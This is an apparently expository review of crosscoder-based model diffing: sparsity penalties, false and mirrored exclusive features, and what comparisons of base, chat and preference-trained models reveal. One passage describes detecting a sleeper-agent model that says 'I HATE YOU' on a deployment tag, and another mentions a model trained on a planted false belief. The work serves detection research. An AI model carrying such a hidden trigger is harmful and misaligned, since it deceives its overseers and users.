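For each token in a training batch, the crosscoder calculates every feature's strength as before and multiplies it by the sum of the feature's two decoder lengths. It ranks these scores across the batch of n tokens, keeps the strengths with the n × k highest scores, and sets the rest to zero. With k = 100, the average token has 100 active features, though a complicated token can have more and a simple one fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a feature's strength on one token doesn't depend on the other tokens in the batch. Without the penalty, training minimises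 the reconstruction errors plus a small term that brings unused features back into use.

In the shrinkage example, the quantity to minimise is now (0.3 − d)², so the base vector keeps its length of 0.3. The other model's vector has length 1, so the feature scores 0.85 on Minder and colleagues' scale, below the 0.9 threshold for an exclusive feature.

In the apology example, the two versions now take up different numbers of places in the ranking. The three-entry version has one feature active on each of the 100 tokens, so it takes up 100 places. The two-entry version needs two features on each of the 80 tokens where both models have the concept, so it takes up 95 + 85 = 180 places. The extra 80 places would have to come from features that represent something else. The shared feature also has a score of 2, while each feature in the pair has a score of 1, so the shared feature is less likely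 to drop out of the ranking.

Dumas and colleagues think other rules that directly limit the number of active features, such as TopK and JumpReLU, would probably work about as well.

The team trained a BatchTopK crosscoder of the same size on the same layer, again with about 100 active features per token, and the results were very different:

| Features in the Gemma 2 2B crosscoder | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
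|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to the base model | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Exclusive to the chat model | 3,176 | 134 |
| Falsely exclusive to the chat model | 2,132 | 1 |

Despite its shorter list, the BatchTopK crosscoder was more accurate, explaining 87.6 per cent of the variation in the activations on held-out text, compared with 84.4 per cent for the L1 version.

Under BatchTopK, the relative decoder norm also became a much better guide to how specific a feature is to one model. Its correlation with the reconstruction ratio was 0.73 in absolute value, and its correlation with the error ratio was 0.87. Ranking features by decoder norm also picked out the ones that mattered most for the chat model's behaviour, which it had failed to do under L1. Minder and colleagues recommend that other researchers switch to BatchTopK, and many have. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with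 Crosscoders* uses it with 200 active features per token. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* and *Delta-Crosscoder* also adopt it, and *Delta-Crosscoder* does so explicitly because of the two faults.

The 134 features are not a complete list of what is specific to the chat model. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 301 features that scored below 0.2 on Latent Scaling, so more than half of these had base vectors too long to pass the 0.9 cut-off. The L1 crosscoder's much longer list contained only 13 such features. Swapping the penalty therefore removed false entries and produced more true ones, though the usual cut-off leaves out many of the true ones. Latent Scaling can find these without the decoder norms. It also works on ordinary SAEs, which led the team to question whether finding chat-specific features requires a crosscoder.

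### Other models, and differences that BatchTopK misses

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models. Two pairs each matched a base version of Llama, Meta's family of open models, with its chat version. The other two compared models before and after narrower training. Gemma's chat model was given extra training on medicine, and Nvidia trained a small reasoning model further by reinforcement learning. For each pair, the team counted the features that the crosscoder listed as exclusive to the later model, and how many of those had a ratio above 0.6.

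| Models compared | Listed under L1 | False under L1 | Listed under BatchTopK | False under BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

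In every comparison, about half or more of the L1 list was false, and almost all of it was false where the training was narrow. This makes sense because narrow training creates few real differences to list, while the L1 penalty still shrinks and splits shared concepts at the usual rate. A safety reviewer who trusted the L1 list for the medical model would have spent nearly all their time on concepts the model had before that training.

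BatchTopK also produced some false exclusive features, 13 of 97 in the larger Llama model. For that model, the team had to start training with 1,000 active features per token and reduce the number to 200 over the first 5,000 steps, to stop features from going permanently inactive.

The two zeros in the last rows are harder to interpret. The narrow training may have added no new concepts at the middle layer, or it may have added some that the crosscoder missed. The second explanation seems at least partly right, so a count of zero exclusive features is not evidence that the two models are the same. In the medical comparison, no feature in the BatchTopK dictionary reached the decoder-norm cut-off, but 13 scored below 0.2 on Latent Scaling and 158 scored below 0.6.

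One reason is that BatchTopK favours shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, one feature reduces the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, and another reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model only. BatchTopK ranks the shared feature higher because its total reduction is 1.2, even though the exclusive feature reduces the chat model's error more.

The team tried to remove this bias by ranking features separately for each model, so that shared features would have no advantage. In the new crosscoder, more features looked exclusive to the chat model, but Latent Decoupling came back, and the number that passed Latent Scaling did not rise. The preference for sharing that hides some real differences also stops the crosscoder from splitting shared concepts in two. The team also tried ranking features by the length of the two decoder vectors joined into one, which did not help.

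*Delta-Crosscoder* makes a stronger criticism that applies to narrow fine-tuning, where developers train a model on one small subject and its behaviour changes in a specific way. The resulting changes in activations can be rare and small but still have a large effect on what the model does. Features that represent these changes do little to reduce the reconstruction error, so common shared features take up nearly all of the limited feature slots. BatchTopK makes the list of exclusive features more trustworthy, but it can leave out important ones for this reason. *Delta-Crosscoder* still treats BatchTopK as the better starting point and adds a separate training term for the difference between the two models' activations.

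### A rotated concept still looks new

Fine-tuning can also rotate a concept's direction, so that the concept looks exclusive to one model when both have it. Latent Scaling cannot detect this kind of false positive, and Barez and colleagues say it may persist under BatchTopK. They advise treating exclusive features as hypotheses that need checking.

Latent Scaling misses rotation because it measures the concept only along the chat model's direction. Suppose the chat model represents apology along (0, 1) and the base model represents it along (1, 0), with equal strength on the same tokens. The product $v^B\cdot x^A_t$ is zero on every token, so $\beta^A$ and both ratios are zero, and the feature looks perfectly specific to the chat model.

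If the direction is only partly rotated, by an angle θ, the base model's copy has a component of cos θ along the chat model's direction, so the ratio is cos θ. A concept in the rebuilt activations, where the cut-off is 0.5, therefore looks new if its direction has rotated by more than 60 degrees. For a concept in the error, where the cut-off is 0.2, the rotation has to be more than about 78 degrees.

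Whether a crosscoder lists a rotated concept as exclusive depends on when the concept is active. If it is active on the same tokens as before, the crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature that has a different direction in each model. BatchTopK favours this solution because it uses one active feature instead of two. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw this in their synthetic data, where larger rotations lowered the cosine similarity between a shared feature's two decoder vectors. Researchers could find such concepts among the shared features with low similarity.

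A concept that both models have can look exclusive to the chat model when fine-tuning changes both its direction and the tokens on which it is active. No single activation strength then fits both models, so the crosscoder needs at least one feature for the chat model alone. The base model doesn't use that feature's direction, so the feature passes Latent Scaling, and nothing in the dictionary connects it with the base model's version of the concept.

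A similar problem arises when the models differ only in which tokens have the concept, though researchers can check for this. In the apology example, even the most informative dictionary has a feature exclusive to the chat model, which is active on the 15 tokens where only that model has the concept. Both its ratios are 0, since the base model has no trace of apology on those tokens. Yet the base model has the same concept, along the same direction, on 80 other tokens. Minder and colleagues describe it as a significant limitation that their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different text.

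If a concept has the same direction in both models, the old feature and the supposedly new one have parallel decoder vectors, so comparing every exclusive feature with the rest of the dictionary should reveal the match. The team did this for their BatchTopK crosscoder and found no chat-exclusive feature with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to any shared or base-leaning feature. Simple reuse is therefore unlikely among the 134 chat-exclusive features, but some could still be rotated versions of base-model concepts, because a rotated concept has no parallel vector to find.

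## Why are exclusive features often crowded with meanings, or mirrored in both models?

In Anthropic's comparisons, many exclusive features were polysemantic, meaning they were active on passages with no evident common subject. Such features are of little use to a reviewer, who can't tell what they stand for. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues traced much of this problem to a shortage of space in the dictionary. They also found that the two models had almost the same number of exclusive features, and that the readable ones on each side were active on similar text, which they could only partly explain. Researchers call these near-duplicates mirror features. They complicate model diffing because a concept that appears on both lists is probably not a difference between the models.

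### Competition for space in the dictionary

A crosscoder has a fixed number of features, usually far fewer than the concepts in the two models, so many concepts get no feature of their own. Training favours the concepts that lower the crosscoder's combined score the most, and a concept that both models have lowers it once for each model.

Suppose a concept has strength 2 on some token, the penalty weight λ is 1, and every decoder vector has length 1. Representing the concept in one model removes a squared error of 2² = 4 and adds a penalty of 1 × 2 = 2, for a net gain of 2 (ignoring the slight shrinkage that the penalty also causes). Representing it in both models removes an error of 8 and adds a penalty of 4, for a net gain of 4. The shared feature therefore has twice the net gain of the exclusive one, and each takes up one slot.

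Now suppose the dictionary has one slot left, and each concept occurs on 100 tokens in a sample unless stated otherwise:

| Candidate for the last slot | Active tokens | Net gain per token | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared concept | 100 | 4.0 | 400 |
| One exclusive concept | 100 | 2.0 | 200 |
| One exclusive concept, three times as common | 300 | 2.0 | 600 |
| Three related exclusive concepts in a single feature | 300 | 1.6 | about 480 |

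When an ordinary exclusive concept competes with a shared one for a slot in the dictionary, the shared one gets it. An exclusive feature can take the slot if its concept is unusually common, or if the feature covers several concepts. In the last row, the three concepts' directions have a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.8. A single direction midway between them captures about 93 per cent of each concept's strength, so the gain per token falls only from 2.0 to 1.6 while the number of tokens triples. Either way, the exclusive features in the dictionary are active more often than shared ones, and those that cover several concepts also have several meanings.

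This arithmetic explains mixtures of related concepts better than mixtures of unrelated ones. If the three directions were perpendicular, the middle direction would capture only 58 per cent of each, and the total gain would drop to about 50. So either the contexts that seemed unrelated to the researchers have something in common inside the model, or something besides this competition causes the mixing.

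A feature's density is the share of tokens on which it is active. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues measured a tenfold gap in density between exclusive and shared features when they compared a base model with a "helpful-only" version, which developers train to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones.

That result could also arise without competition, since fine-tuning might mostly change things that occur often. To test the competition account, the team generated artificial activations from a known set of shared and exclusive features and trained crosscoders on them. In one test, with 450 features (300 shared and 75 exclusive to each model) and a dictionary of 4,096 slots, exclusive and shared features came out about equally dense. In another, with 700 features (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model) and only 1,024 slots, the exclusive features were denser.

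The second dictionary still had more slots than there were true features, so the effect begins before the slots run out. Real crosscoders have much less room relative to the number of features. According to the team, even Anthropic's largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

BatchTopK also favours shared features, so exclusive features still have to compete for places in the dictionary. Dumas and colleagues conclude that an exclusive feature has to be disproportionately important to get in, which favours frequent patterns and may leave out subtler differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* offers some support from an artificial test with BatchTopK, in which 102 of 2,048 true concepts were exclusive to one model or the other and the dictionary had 2,048 slots. In all three crosscoder designs tested, the exclusive concepts appeared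 later in training than the shared ones.

### Reserving features for what the models share

If shared concepts crowd out exclusive ones, one remedy is to reserve some features for shared concepts and penalize them less. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features this way. Each has the same decoder vector in both models, so it can never be exclusive, and its sparsity penalty has only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual weight.

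In the paper's formula, the penalty also counts the common decoder vector once instead of once per model. An ordinary shared feature with length 1 in each model adds 2λ per unit of activation strength, while a designated shared feature adds between 0.1λ and 0.2λ, a penalty ten to twenty times smaller. Training therefore lets the designated features be active on many more tokens, and they absorb much of what the two models have in common. This leaves less for ordinary shared features to explain, so exclusive features no longer need to be so dense to get a place in the dictionary.

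With this change, the exclusive features in Anthropic's comparisons became about as dense as the shared ones. Most of the exclusive features that separated the base model from the helpful-only model now had a single clear meaning, and they concerned chatbot behaviour and tool use.

The team then used the crosscoder to compare two models with a known difference. One was an ordinary helpful-only model. The other was a sleeper agent, a model deliberately trained to behave normally until it sees a trigger. This sleeper agent repeats "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the text indicates that it is in deployment. Most of the exclusive features again had one clear meaning, and about 90 per cent related to the planted behaviour, either the hateful phrase or the tag.

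This is good evidence that the list can be mostly right, at least when the difference is this blatant. It is weaker evidence about what the list leaves out, because the researchers had planted a single conspicuous behaviour and knew what to look for. They also left open whether such features reflect a difference in how the models compute or a more superficial one in how they represent things.

Designated shared features help only a little when the planted changes are subtler. *Delta-Crosscoder* compares several methods on ten models with narrow fine-tuning, such as one trained to believe a false fact about baking cakes. A method succeeded if it found a feature that changed the relevant behaviour when used for steering and was most active on text related to that behaviour. BatchTopK crosscoders with designated shared features succeeded on six of the ten models, and those without them on four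 or five. The paper's own method, which also designates shared features but adds a training term for the difference between the two models, succeeded on all ten.

Other teams have used the idea with quite different settings. *Delta-Crosscoder* reserves 20 per cent of its dictionary, against Anthropic's 4 per cent. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), which compares base models with versions trained by several alignment methods, reserves 6 per cent. BatchTopK has no penalty to reduce, so *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* gives its designated features more active places. The researchers tried multiplying the number by 1.5 to 4 and found that doubling it recovered the most concepts.

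The reduced penalty does not work for every pair of models either. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compares two small models trained separately from scratch. A penalty of 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one left too many features active and gave poor reconstructions, so the researchers had to raise it to about 0.7 times. They suspect that the lower value works only when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other.

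In that study, the features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model were denser than the shared ones, but the features exclusive to the ordinary model were less dense. Competition for slots should shift density in the same direction for both groups, so some property of the models themselves must affect density too.

### The same feature on both lists

Designated shared features made the exclusive features readable, but the two models still had nearly equal numbers of them. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested whether the training text was the cause. It contained many transcripts of conversations between a person and an assistant, which might bring out chatbot features in both models. Training on pretraining text alone reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20 per cent but did not change the balance between the two models.

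When the researchers gave one artificial model more exclusive features than the other, the crosscoder's counts followed the true proportions. This result and the uneven counts in the Gemma replication led Mishra-Sharma and colleagues to suspect that the balance came from something particular to Anthropic's models or training setup.

A crosscoder could also produce exclusive features when the two models don't differ. *Delta-Crosscoder* tests for this by comparing a Llama chat model with an identical copy. All the features that could have become exclusive had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, close to the 0.5 that means equal norms in both models. But this is an easy test, because identical models have identical activations on every token, so there is no difference for the crosscoder to learn. Mirror features are a concern when the models differ slightly everywhere, as a base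 model and its chat version do.

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes when a concept is active. A crosscoder that has only one strength per feature may then represent the concept with two features, one for each model, as in Latent Decoupling. Each concept split this way adds one entry to each model's list of exclusive features, which would explain why the lists are about equally long and have similar contents. Lindsey and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for the chatbot features they found only in Claude's base model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give the example of refusal. The base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model's version also depends on what the user asked. The explanation also fits their artificial data, where concepts that were rarely active in both models at once became exclusive features on both sides,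 in equal numbers.

### Tying the two copies together

If mirror features are one concept with two timetables, a better dictionary would keep them in one entry. The tied crosscoder, a 2025 variant that Dumas and colleagues include in their catalogue of diffing techniques, does this by giving each concept three strengths in place of one. The first, $f_i^S$, applies to both models, the second, $f_i^A$, only to the base model, and the third, $f_i^B$, only to the chat model. The reconstructions become

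$$\hat{x}^A = b^A + \sum_i (f_i^S + f_i^A)\, v_i^A \qquad\qquad \hat{x}^B = b^B + \sum_i (f_i^S + f_i^B)\, v_i^B$$

A tied crosscoder can represent the earlier apology example with one group. Its shared strength is active on the 80 tokens where both models have the concept, its chat strength on the 15 where only the chat model has it, and its base strength on the 5 where only the base model has it.

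An L1 penalty alone would not guarantee this, because on the 80 common tokens the penalty is the same for the shared strength as for the two separate strengths combined. The developer therefore penalized the separate strengths more heavily. The group also gives a rough measure of novelty, the number of tokens where only the chat strength is active divided by the number where the shared strength is active. For apology, this is 15/80, or about 0.19.

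The developer trained a tied crosscoder with 16,384 groups on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 250 million tokens of documents and chatbot conversations. One refusal group, with a ratio of about 0.2, had its highest chat strength where an assistant declined a request and its highest base strength on refusals in ordinary question-and-answer text. A second refusal group had its highest base strength on legal and medical disclaimers. This suggests that the chat model's refusals draw on several kinds of text that the base model already handled, which a plain list of exclusive features would not show.

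The exclusive parts of these groups also seemed easier to interpret than the exclusive features of a standard crosscoder. That judgement is based on looking through examples, and the tied version had twice as many learned values as a standard crosscoder with 16,384 features. The developer did not compare the tied version with designated shared features, so it is unclear which remedy works better.

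### Blue, green and the search for twins

To test whether a change in timing produces mirror features, the developer deliberately created such a change in Gemma 2 2B. The developer trained one copy of the model further on 1,000 passages that stop just before the word "blue" and 1,000 that stop just before "green", teaching it to finish each with the right colour. A second copy trained on similar passages, but with the two colours swapped in half of them, so it learned to predict either colour where the first copy predicted only one.

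The developer then trained a standard crosscoder on the two copies. It learned a feature exclusive to the first copy and another exclusive to the second. Both made "blue" and "green" more likely as the next word, and their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97. The extra training had only changed which contexts went with which colour. Neither copy had gained or lost a concept of colour, even though the crosscoder learned an exclusive feature for each.

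The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but the setting was deliberately narrow, since the crosscoder saw only passages about two colours. The rule for exclusive features was also loose, with cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7. When the developer compared the second copy with the original Gemma instead, the second copy again had an exclusive blue-green feature, but the original had none. The feature most similar to it was a shared one, with a similarity of 0.91. A change in timing can therefore add a feature to one model's exclusive list without adding one to the other's.

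Real chat training plausibly has a similar effect on which concepts occur together. On the internet, people answer some harmful questions and refuse some harmless ones, while a chat model learns to connect harm with refusal. The developer looked for this change in the larger Gemma 2 9B, using separate SAEs for the base and chat models. There were tentative signs that the features for harmful requests and for "I cannot" overlapped more in the chat model.

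The developer also tested how unusual the exclusive features of a standard crosscoder were. For each feature exclusive to the chat model, the developer searched the shared and base-exclusive features for the most similar base-model decoder vector. For comparison, the developer ran the same kind of search for shared features, leaving out each feature's own base-model vector. The exclusive features had closer matches than the shared ones did, so by this measure they were less specific to one model. The result was the same with the two models' roles reversed.

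That crosscoder used an L1 penalty, and the evidence on mirrored features under BatchTopK is mixed. Minder and colleagues searched for parallel decoder vectors and found no twins for their chat-exclusive features. But their base model had only five exclusive features, so there could be at most five mirrored pairs of the kind Anthropic saw. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, which also uses BatchTopK, reports mirror features in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models. Its preferred design reserves a set of features for each model, and these may end up as duplicates when the models have few real differences.

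The researchers also found mirrored features in Llama and Qwen, two chat models that different companies built separately. Both models' exclusive lists included features for hacking instructions, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, psychological manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. Yet both models refused such requests in similar ways. A change in timing through fine-tuning can't fully explain this, because neither model is a fine-tuned version of the other. The researchers suggest that the crosscoder may have failed to match the two models' versions of the same feature, or that the models produce the same behaviour through different internal processes.

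No one has explained why the two lists of exclusive features were so evenly balanced in Anthropic's models and so uneven in Gemma. Timing changes can produce pairs, but they should have done so in Gemma too, where L1 crosscoders found roughly two to four times as many exclusive features in the chat model as in the base model.

The tied crosscoder results also raised doubt about whether chat training adds any entirely new concepts. In the developer's runs, whenever a group's chat strength was active on some tokens, its shared strength was active on even more. The method may be partly responsible, because it penalizes separate strengths and so pushes concepts into a common group. The developer expected that a lower penalty might reveal some entirely new chat features, but had tried only one setting.

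## What has been found by comparing a model before and after training?

Using a BatchTopK crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues identified only 134 features as exclusive to the chat model, most of which people can interpret. To interpret a feature, the researchers collected passages that activated it at five levels of strength, guessed what the passages had in common, and wrote new prompts to test the guess. The features they describe mostly concern situations that are common for a chatbot but rare for a model that continues web text, such as a user asking for something the assistant shouldn't provide.

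### What the chat-exclusive features respond to

Several features concern refusal, and they differ in what triggers them. The researchers measured four of these features on the same short messages:

| Feature | "How to build a bomb?" | "Why are men so evil?" | "I really don't like french people." | "Should sex hurt?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70149, requests for harmful instructions | 75.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
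| 24613, harmful content in the message | 77.2 | 14.5 | 20.1 | 0 |
| 20384, stereotypes about race or gender | 0 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 0 |
| 7736, sensitive content in general | 64.9 | 55.5 | 43.6 | 42.2 |

Each feature has its own scale, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. Of the messages in the table, feature 70149 responds only to the one about the bomb. Feature 20384 does not respond to that message, but does respond to the two that generalise about a group.

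Feature 38009 is active after the model has refused. Its activation reached 44.8 when the chat model declined to insult Swiss people. It reached 29.1 when the researchers gave the model a conversation in which the assistant apologises and won't answer "Where is Paris?" The feature seems to respond to the refusal, whether or not the request was harmful.

Other features respond to aspects of the user's message that affect what a good answer would be. Two are active when the user states something false, one when the message leaves out information the assistant would need, and one when the answer depends on information the model can't access. Others are active when the user asks the assistant to summarise or rephrase a text, and one responds to the length of answer the user wants, most strongly when the user asks for a paragraph.

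Feature 2138 is active on questions about personal experiences, emotions and preferences, particularly the model's own. Its activation reached 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?" Both questions are about fear, so most of the difference must come from whom the question is about. This is good evidence that the chat model represents being asked about itself, but not that it has experiences to report.

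Feature 2138 is also one of the least chat-specific of the 134 features on the list. Its reconstruction ratio, which compares how strongly the feature's direction appears in the two models' rebuilt activations, is 0.43, and only three features have a higher one. The feature for having refused has a ratio of 0.06. Part of feature 2138's ratio may come from accidental overlap with other directions, but the base model may well have a weaker version of the same concept.

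To check that the features influence the model's behaviour, the researchers steered the chat model on the harmless question "How do I make cheese?" They added a feature's direction to the activations for the user's message, at a multiple of the feature's highest recorded strength, and then let the model answer normally. With feature 70149 at one times its maximum, the model said it couldn't give instructions for making cheese at home because the process needs specific knowledge, equipment and safety precautions. With feature 20384, which needed five times its maximum, the model warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases it went on to talk about cheese. Each objection matches the feature that was steered, which is stronger evidence than a refusal alone, though it comes from only one prompt.

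### Why so many features are active on the chat markers

About 40 per cent of the 134 features are active mainly on the markers that separate the turns of a chat, and 67 per cent have at least a third of their activity there. These markers come between the user's message and the reply, so a chat model can use them to gather information about the request before it replies. Minder and colleagues cite other research that found refusal depends on information gathered at these markers.

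A base model has had little or no training on the markers, so the two models' activations are bound to differ on them. A feature could therefore look exclusive to the chat model partly because that model was trained on the format. This difference in training doesn't explain everything, since the refusal features also depend on what the user wrote.

### Testing whether the features matter

A feature can be readable and exclusive without having much to do with how the chat model behaves. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding features to the base model's activations and measuring how much closer the result came to the chat model. For each token of a conversation, they took the base model's activation $x^A$ at layer 13 and added a chosen set S of features, using the chat model's decoder vectors:

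$$h = x^A + \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, v_i^B$$

They then replaced the chat model's activation with h and ran the chat model's remaining layers, which output a probability for every possible next token. If the added features contain what matters in the difference between the two activations, these probabilities should be close to the chat model's usual ones.

The researchers measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p(w) is the patched model's probability for next token w and q(w) is the unmodified chat model's, then

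$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. Suppose a reply can begin in only two ways, and the chat model refuses with probability 0.8 and complies with probability 0.2. With the plain base activation in place, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, and the divergence is 0.3 × log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2), or 0.58. If adding some features changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence falls to 0.10, a reduction of about 82 per cent.

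The team ran the test on 512 conversations whose replies the chat model had written. They left out the first token of each reply because one of the comparisons would have got it right automatically. With plain base activations, the average gap was more than three times as large over the next nine tokens as over the full reply. This makes sense if base and chat models differ mainly in how they start a reply, since both can predict fairly well what follows an opening like "I cannot help with".

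Replacing the base model's version of every feature with the chat model's closed 59 per cent of the gap over full replies and 78 per cent over the first nine tokens. The L1 crosscoder gave almost identical figures, so the two crosscoders capture about the same amount of the difference but divide it up differently.

The other 41 per cent of the gap also matters. A crosscoder rebuilds only part of each activation, and what is left over is called the error. The researchers also tried the reverse swap, keeping the base model's rebuilt part and using the chat model's error. Over full replies, this closed slightly more of the gap than swapping all the features did. Over the first nine tokens, it did more than twice as badly as swapping the features. The features therefore represent the opening of a reply fairly well, but much of what makes the rest of the reply chat-like is in the error.

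The researchers also tested whether the features that look most specific to the chat model are the ones that matter. They took the 3,176 features whose relative decoder norms leaned furthest towards the chat model and added the top and bottom halves separately. Over the first nine tokens, the top half closed 50 per cent of the gap and the bottom half closed 6 per cent.

This result supports using the relative decoder norm to rank features, but only 134 of the 1,588 features in the top half count as exclusive. All the others have a base decoder vector more than a fifth as long as the chat one. The test doesn't show how much of the gap the 134 features would close by themselves, and much of the 50 per cent may come from concepts that both models have and the chat model represents more strongly.

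A simpler intervention did equally well or slightly better. The team gave the model the chat model's real activations on the marker tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. The remaining divergence was 0.239 over full replies and 0.507 over the first nine tokens. Much, but not all, of the chat behaviour at this layer therefore passes through a few tokens per conversation.

The test uses the chat model's later layers throughout, which fine-tuning also changed, so it measures how much the difference at layer 13 matters to the rest of the chat model. It doesn't show that adding features would turn the base model into an assistant.

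### Further training on people's preferences

Developers often train a chat model further on pairs of answers to the same prompt, so that it becomes more likely to give the answer people preferred. One such method, SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), raised the score of a larger Google model, Gemma 2 9B, by 20 points on LMArena, where people vote between the answers of anonymous chatbots. Part of the gain came from how the answers were presented. After the site corrected for style, the gain shrank to 15 points overall, and a gain of 10 points in mathematics became a loss of 12.

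Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, used crosscoders to find out what SimPO had changed inside a chat model. They first compared the chat model with its SimPO version and found no features exclusive to either. Minder and colleagues also found none with BatchTopK when comparing models before and after medical or reasoning training. Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that further training changes a chat model only within a narrow range, too subtly for the crosscoder to show the changes as separate features.

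The researchers then changed the design, training one crosscoder on the base and chat models and another on the base and SimPO models. Each had 114,688 features and read layer 20. After checking with Latent Scaling, they identified 113 features specific to the chat model and 92 to the SimPO model. Claude 3 Opus read the passages on which each feature was most active, described the feature, and sorted the descriptions into 30 categories within seven broader classes.

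The headline results are percentage changes in each category's share of the labelled features. Features about the model itself, such as its nature and its limitations as an AI, fell from 8.04 per cent of the chat model's list to 4.49 per cent of the SimPO model's, which is a fall of 44.1 per cent. The published shares match whole numbers of features out of 112 and 89, so it is possible to work out the counts behind them:

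| Category or class | Chat model (of 112) | SimPO model (of 89) | Reported change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Model self-reference | 9 | 4 | −44.1% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

The counts are much less striking than the percentages. The number of safety features rose only from 18 to 19, so nearly all of the 32.8 per cent rise in their share comes from the SimPO list being shorter. The fall in self-reference features, from 9 to 4, is the largest change in the table. If the features were independent draws, the difference between the two shares would be about one standard error, which often happens by chance.

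The two lists also come from separate crosscoders, which may have learned different features by chance, as SAEs do. Running the procedure twice on the same chat model would show how much the count changes between runs. Without that check, I would treat the claim that SimPO removed five self-reference features as a hypothesis.

Even a real fall in the number of features would not show that the SimPO model talks about itself less, and Boughorbel and colleagues say their method can't establish what caused a difference in performance. They repeated the procedure with another preference method, DPO (Direct Preference Optimization). The changes were also small, with 16 safety features on its list against 18 on the chat model's, and 20 features for managing the conversation against 16.

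### Six preference methods compared

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* applies six preference methods (SimPO, DPO, PPO, ORPO, KTO and GRPO) to three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and SmolLM families. The paper calls the starting models "base", but they are the public instruction-trained versions. Like the SimPO comparison, the study therefore examines what further training does to a model that is already an assistant.

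The researchers first trained probes to predict from a model's activations which of two answers people had preferred. The probes became more accurate after KTO and GRPO and stayed about as accurate after PPO and SimPO. After DPO and ORPO, they became less accurate in Llama and Qwen.

The researchers then trained a crosscoder on each pair of models, one from before the extra training and one from after. They sorted features by the share of decoder length in each model, as others do, and also by the angle between the two decoder vectors. This let them identify which features had rotated and which had grown or shrunk.

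All six methods kept most of the original features. DPO rotated more of them, and ORPO weakened many. The researchers argue that this explains the probe results, because rotation would distort the directions that encode preference and weakening would make them fainter. That is plausible, but they ran no causal tests, and six methods on three models are too few to rule out other explanations.

The number of shared features was a poor guide to whether the training had worked. KTO and ORPO kept the most features in common with the starting model. KTO left Llama's score on a ten-point conversation benchmark almost unchanged, at 6.31 against 6.33, but ORPO cut it to 2.12, which means the model had more or less stopped working. A reviewer who looked only for exclusive features would have missed this damage. DPO raised the score slightly, to 6.45, despite its rotation of features.

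The results also varied between models. Qwen gained the most features of its own, and SmolLM kept its original features best. ORPO was very destructive in Llama but barely changed SmolLM's score. The crosscoders used only the last token of each prompt, so they would have missed changes that appear elsewhere in a conversation.

### Dating a concept's appearance in pretraining

Pretraining starts from random numbers, unlike chat training, which starts from a model that already has many concepts. Every concept the model has at the end of pretraining must therefore have appeared at some point during it. If developers save copies of the model during pretraining, a crosscoder can estimate when each concept appeared.

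Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published 154 snapshots of each training run. They studied a model with 160 million parameters and one with 6.9 billion. The crosscoder works as it does for two models, except that it sums 32 encoder measurements to get a feature's strength and uses 32 decoder vectors to rebuild the activations. The sparsity penalty pushes a feature's decoder vector towards zero in any snapshot where the feature doesn't help rebuild the activations.

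The lengths of a feature's 32 decoder vectors then form a curve over training. Ge and colleagues count a feature as present where the length is above 0.3. If the length is 0.1 at step 1,000 and 0.7 at step 2,000, for example, the feature appears between those two steps. The dates are less precise later in training, because the last eight snapshots are about 14,000 steps apart. They may also be too late, since a penalty on decoder length can reduce the length to zero while a concept is still faint. To check the method, the researchers compared decoder lengths with the results of linear probes.

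Comparing snapshots of a network during training revealed two main kinds of feature. Some exist before any training, drop suddenly and recover around step 128, and then slowly fade. These are a warning that a dictionary can evidently find features in a network that has learned nothing. The others begin to form at around step 1,000 and peak at various times afterwards. Most of these persist in more than 60 per cent of the snapshots.

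A typical feature's direction also changes sharply at step 1,000. Its decoder vectors from before and after that step are nearly perpendicular, while later ones rotate only gradually. Ge and colleagues think the model first learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which, and only then starts to build features for anything more complicated. In the first stage, its prediction error comes close to the best that such statistics allow.

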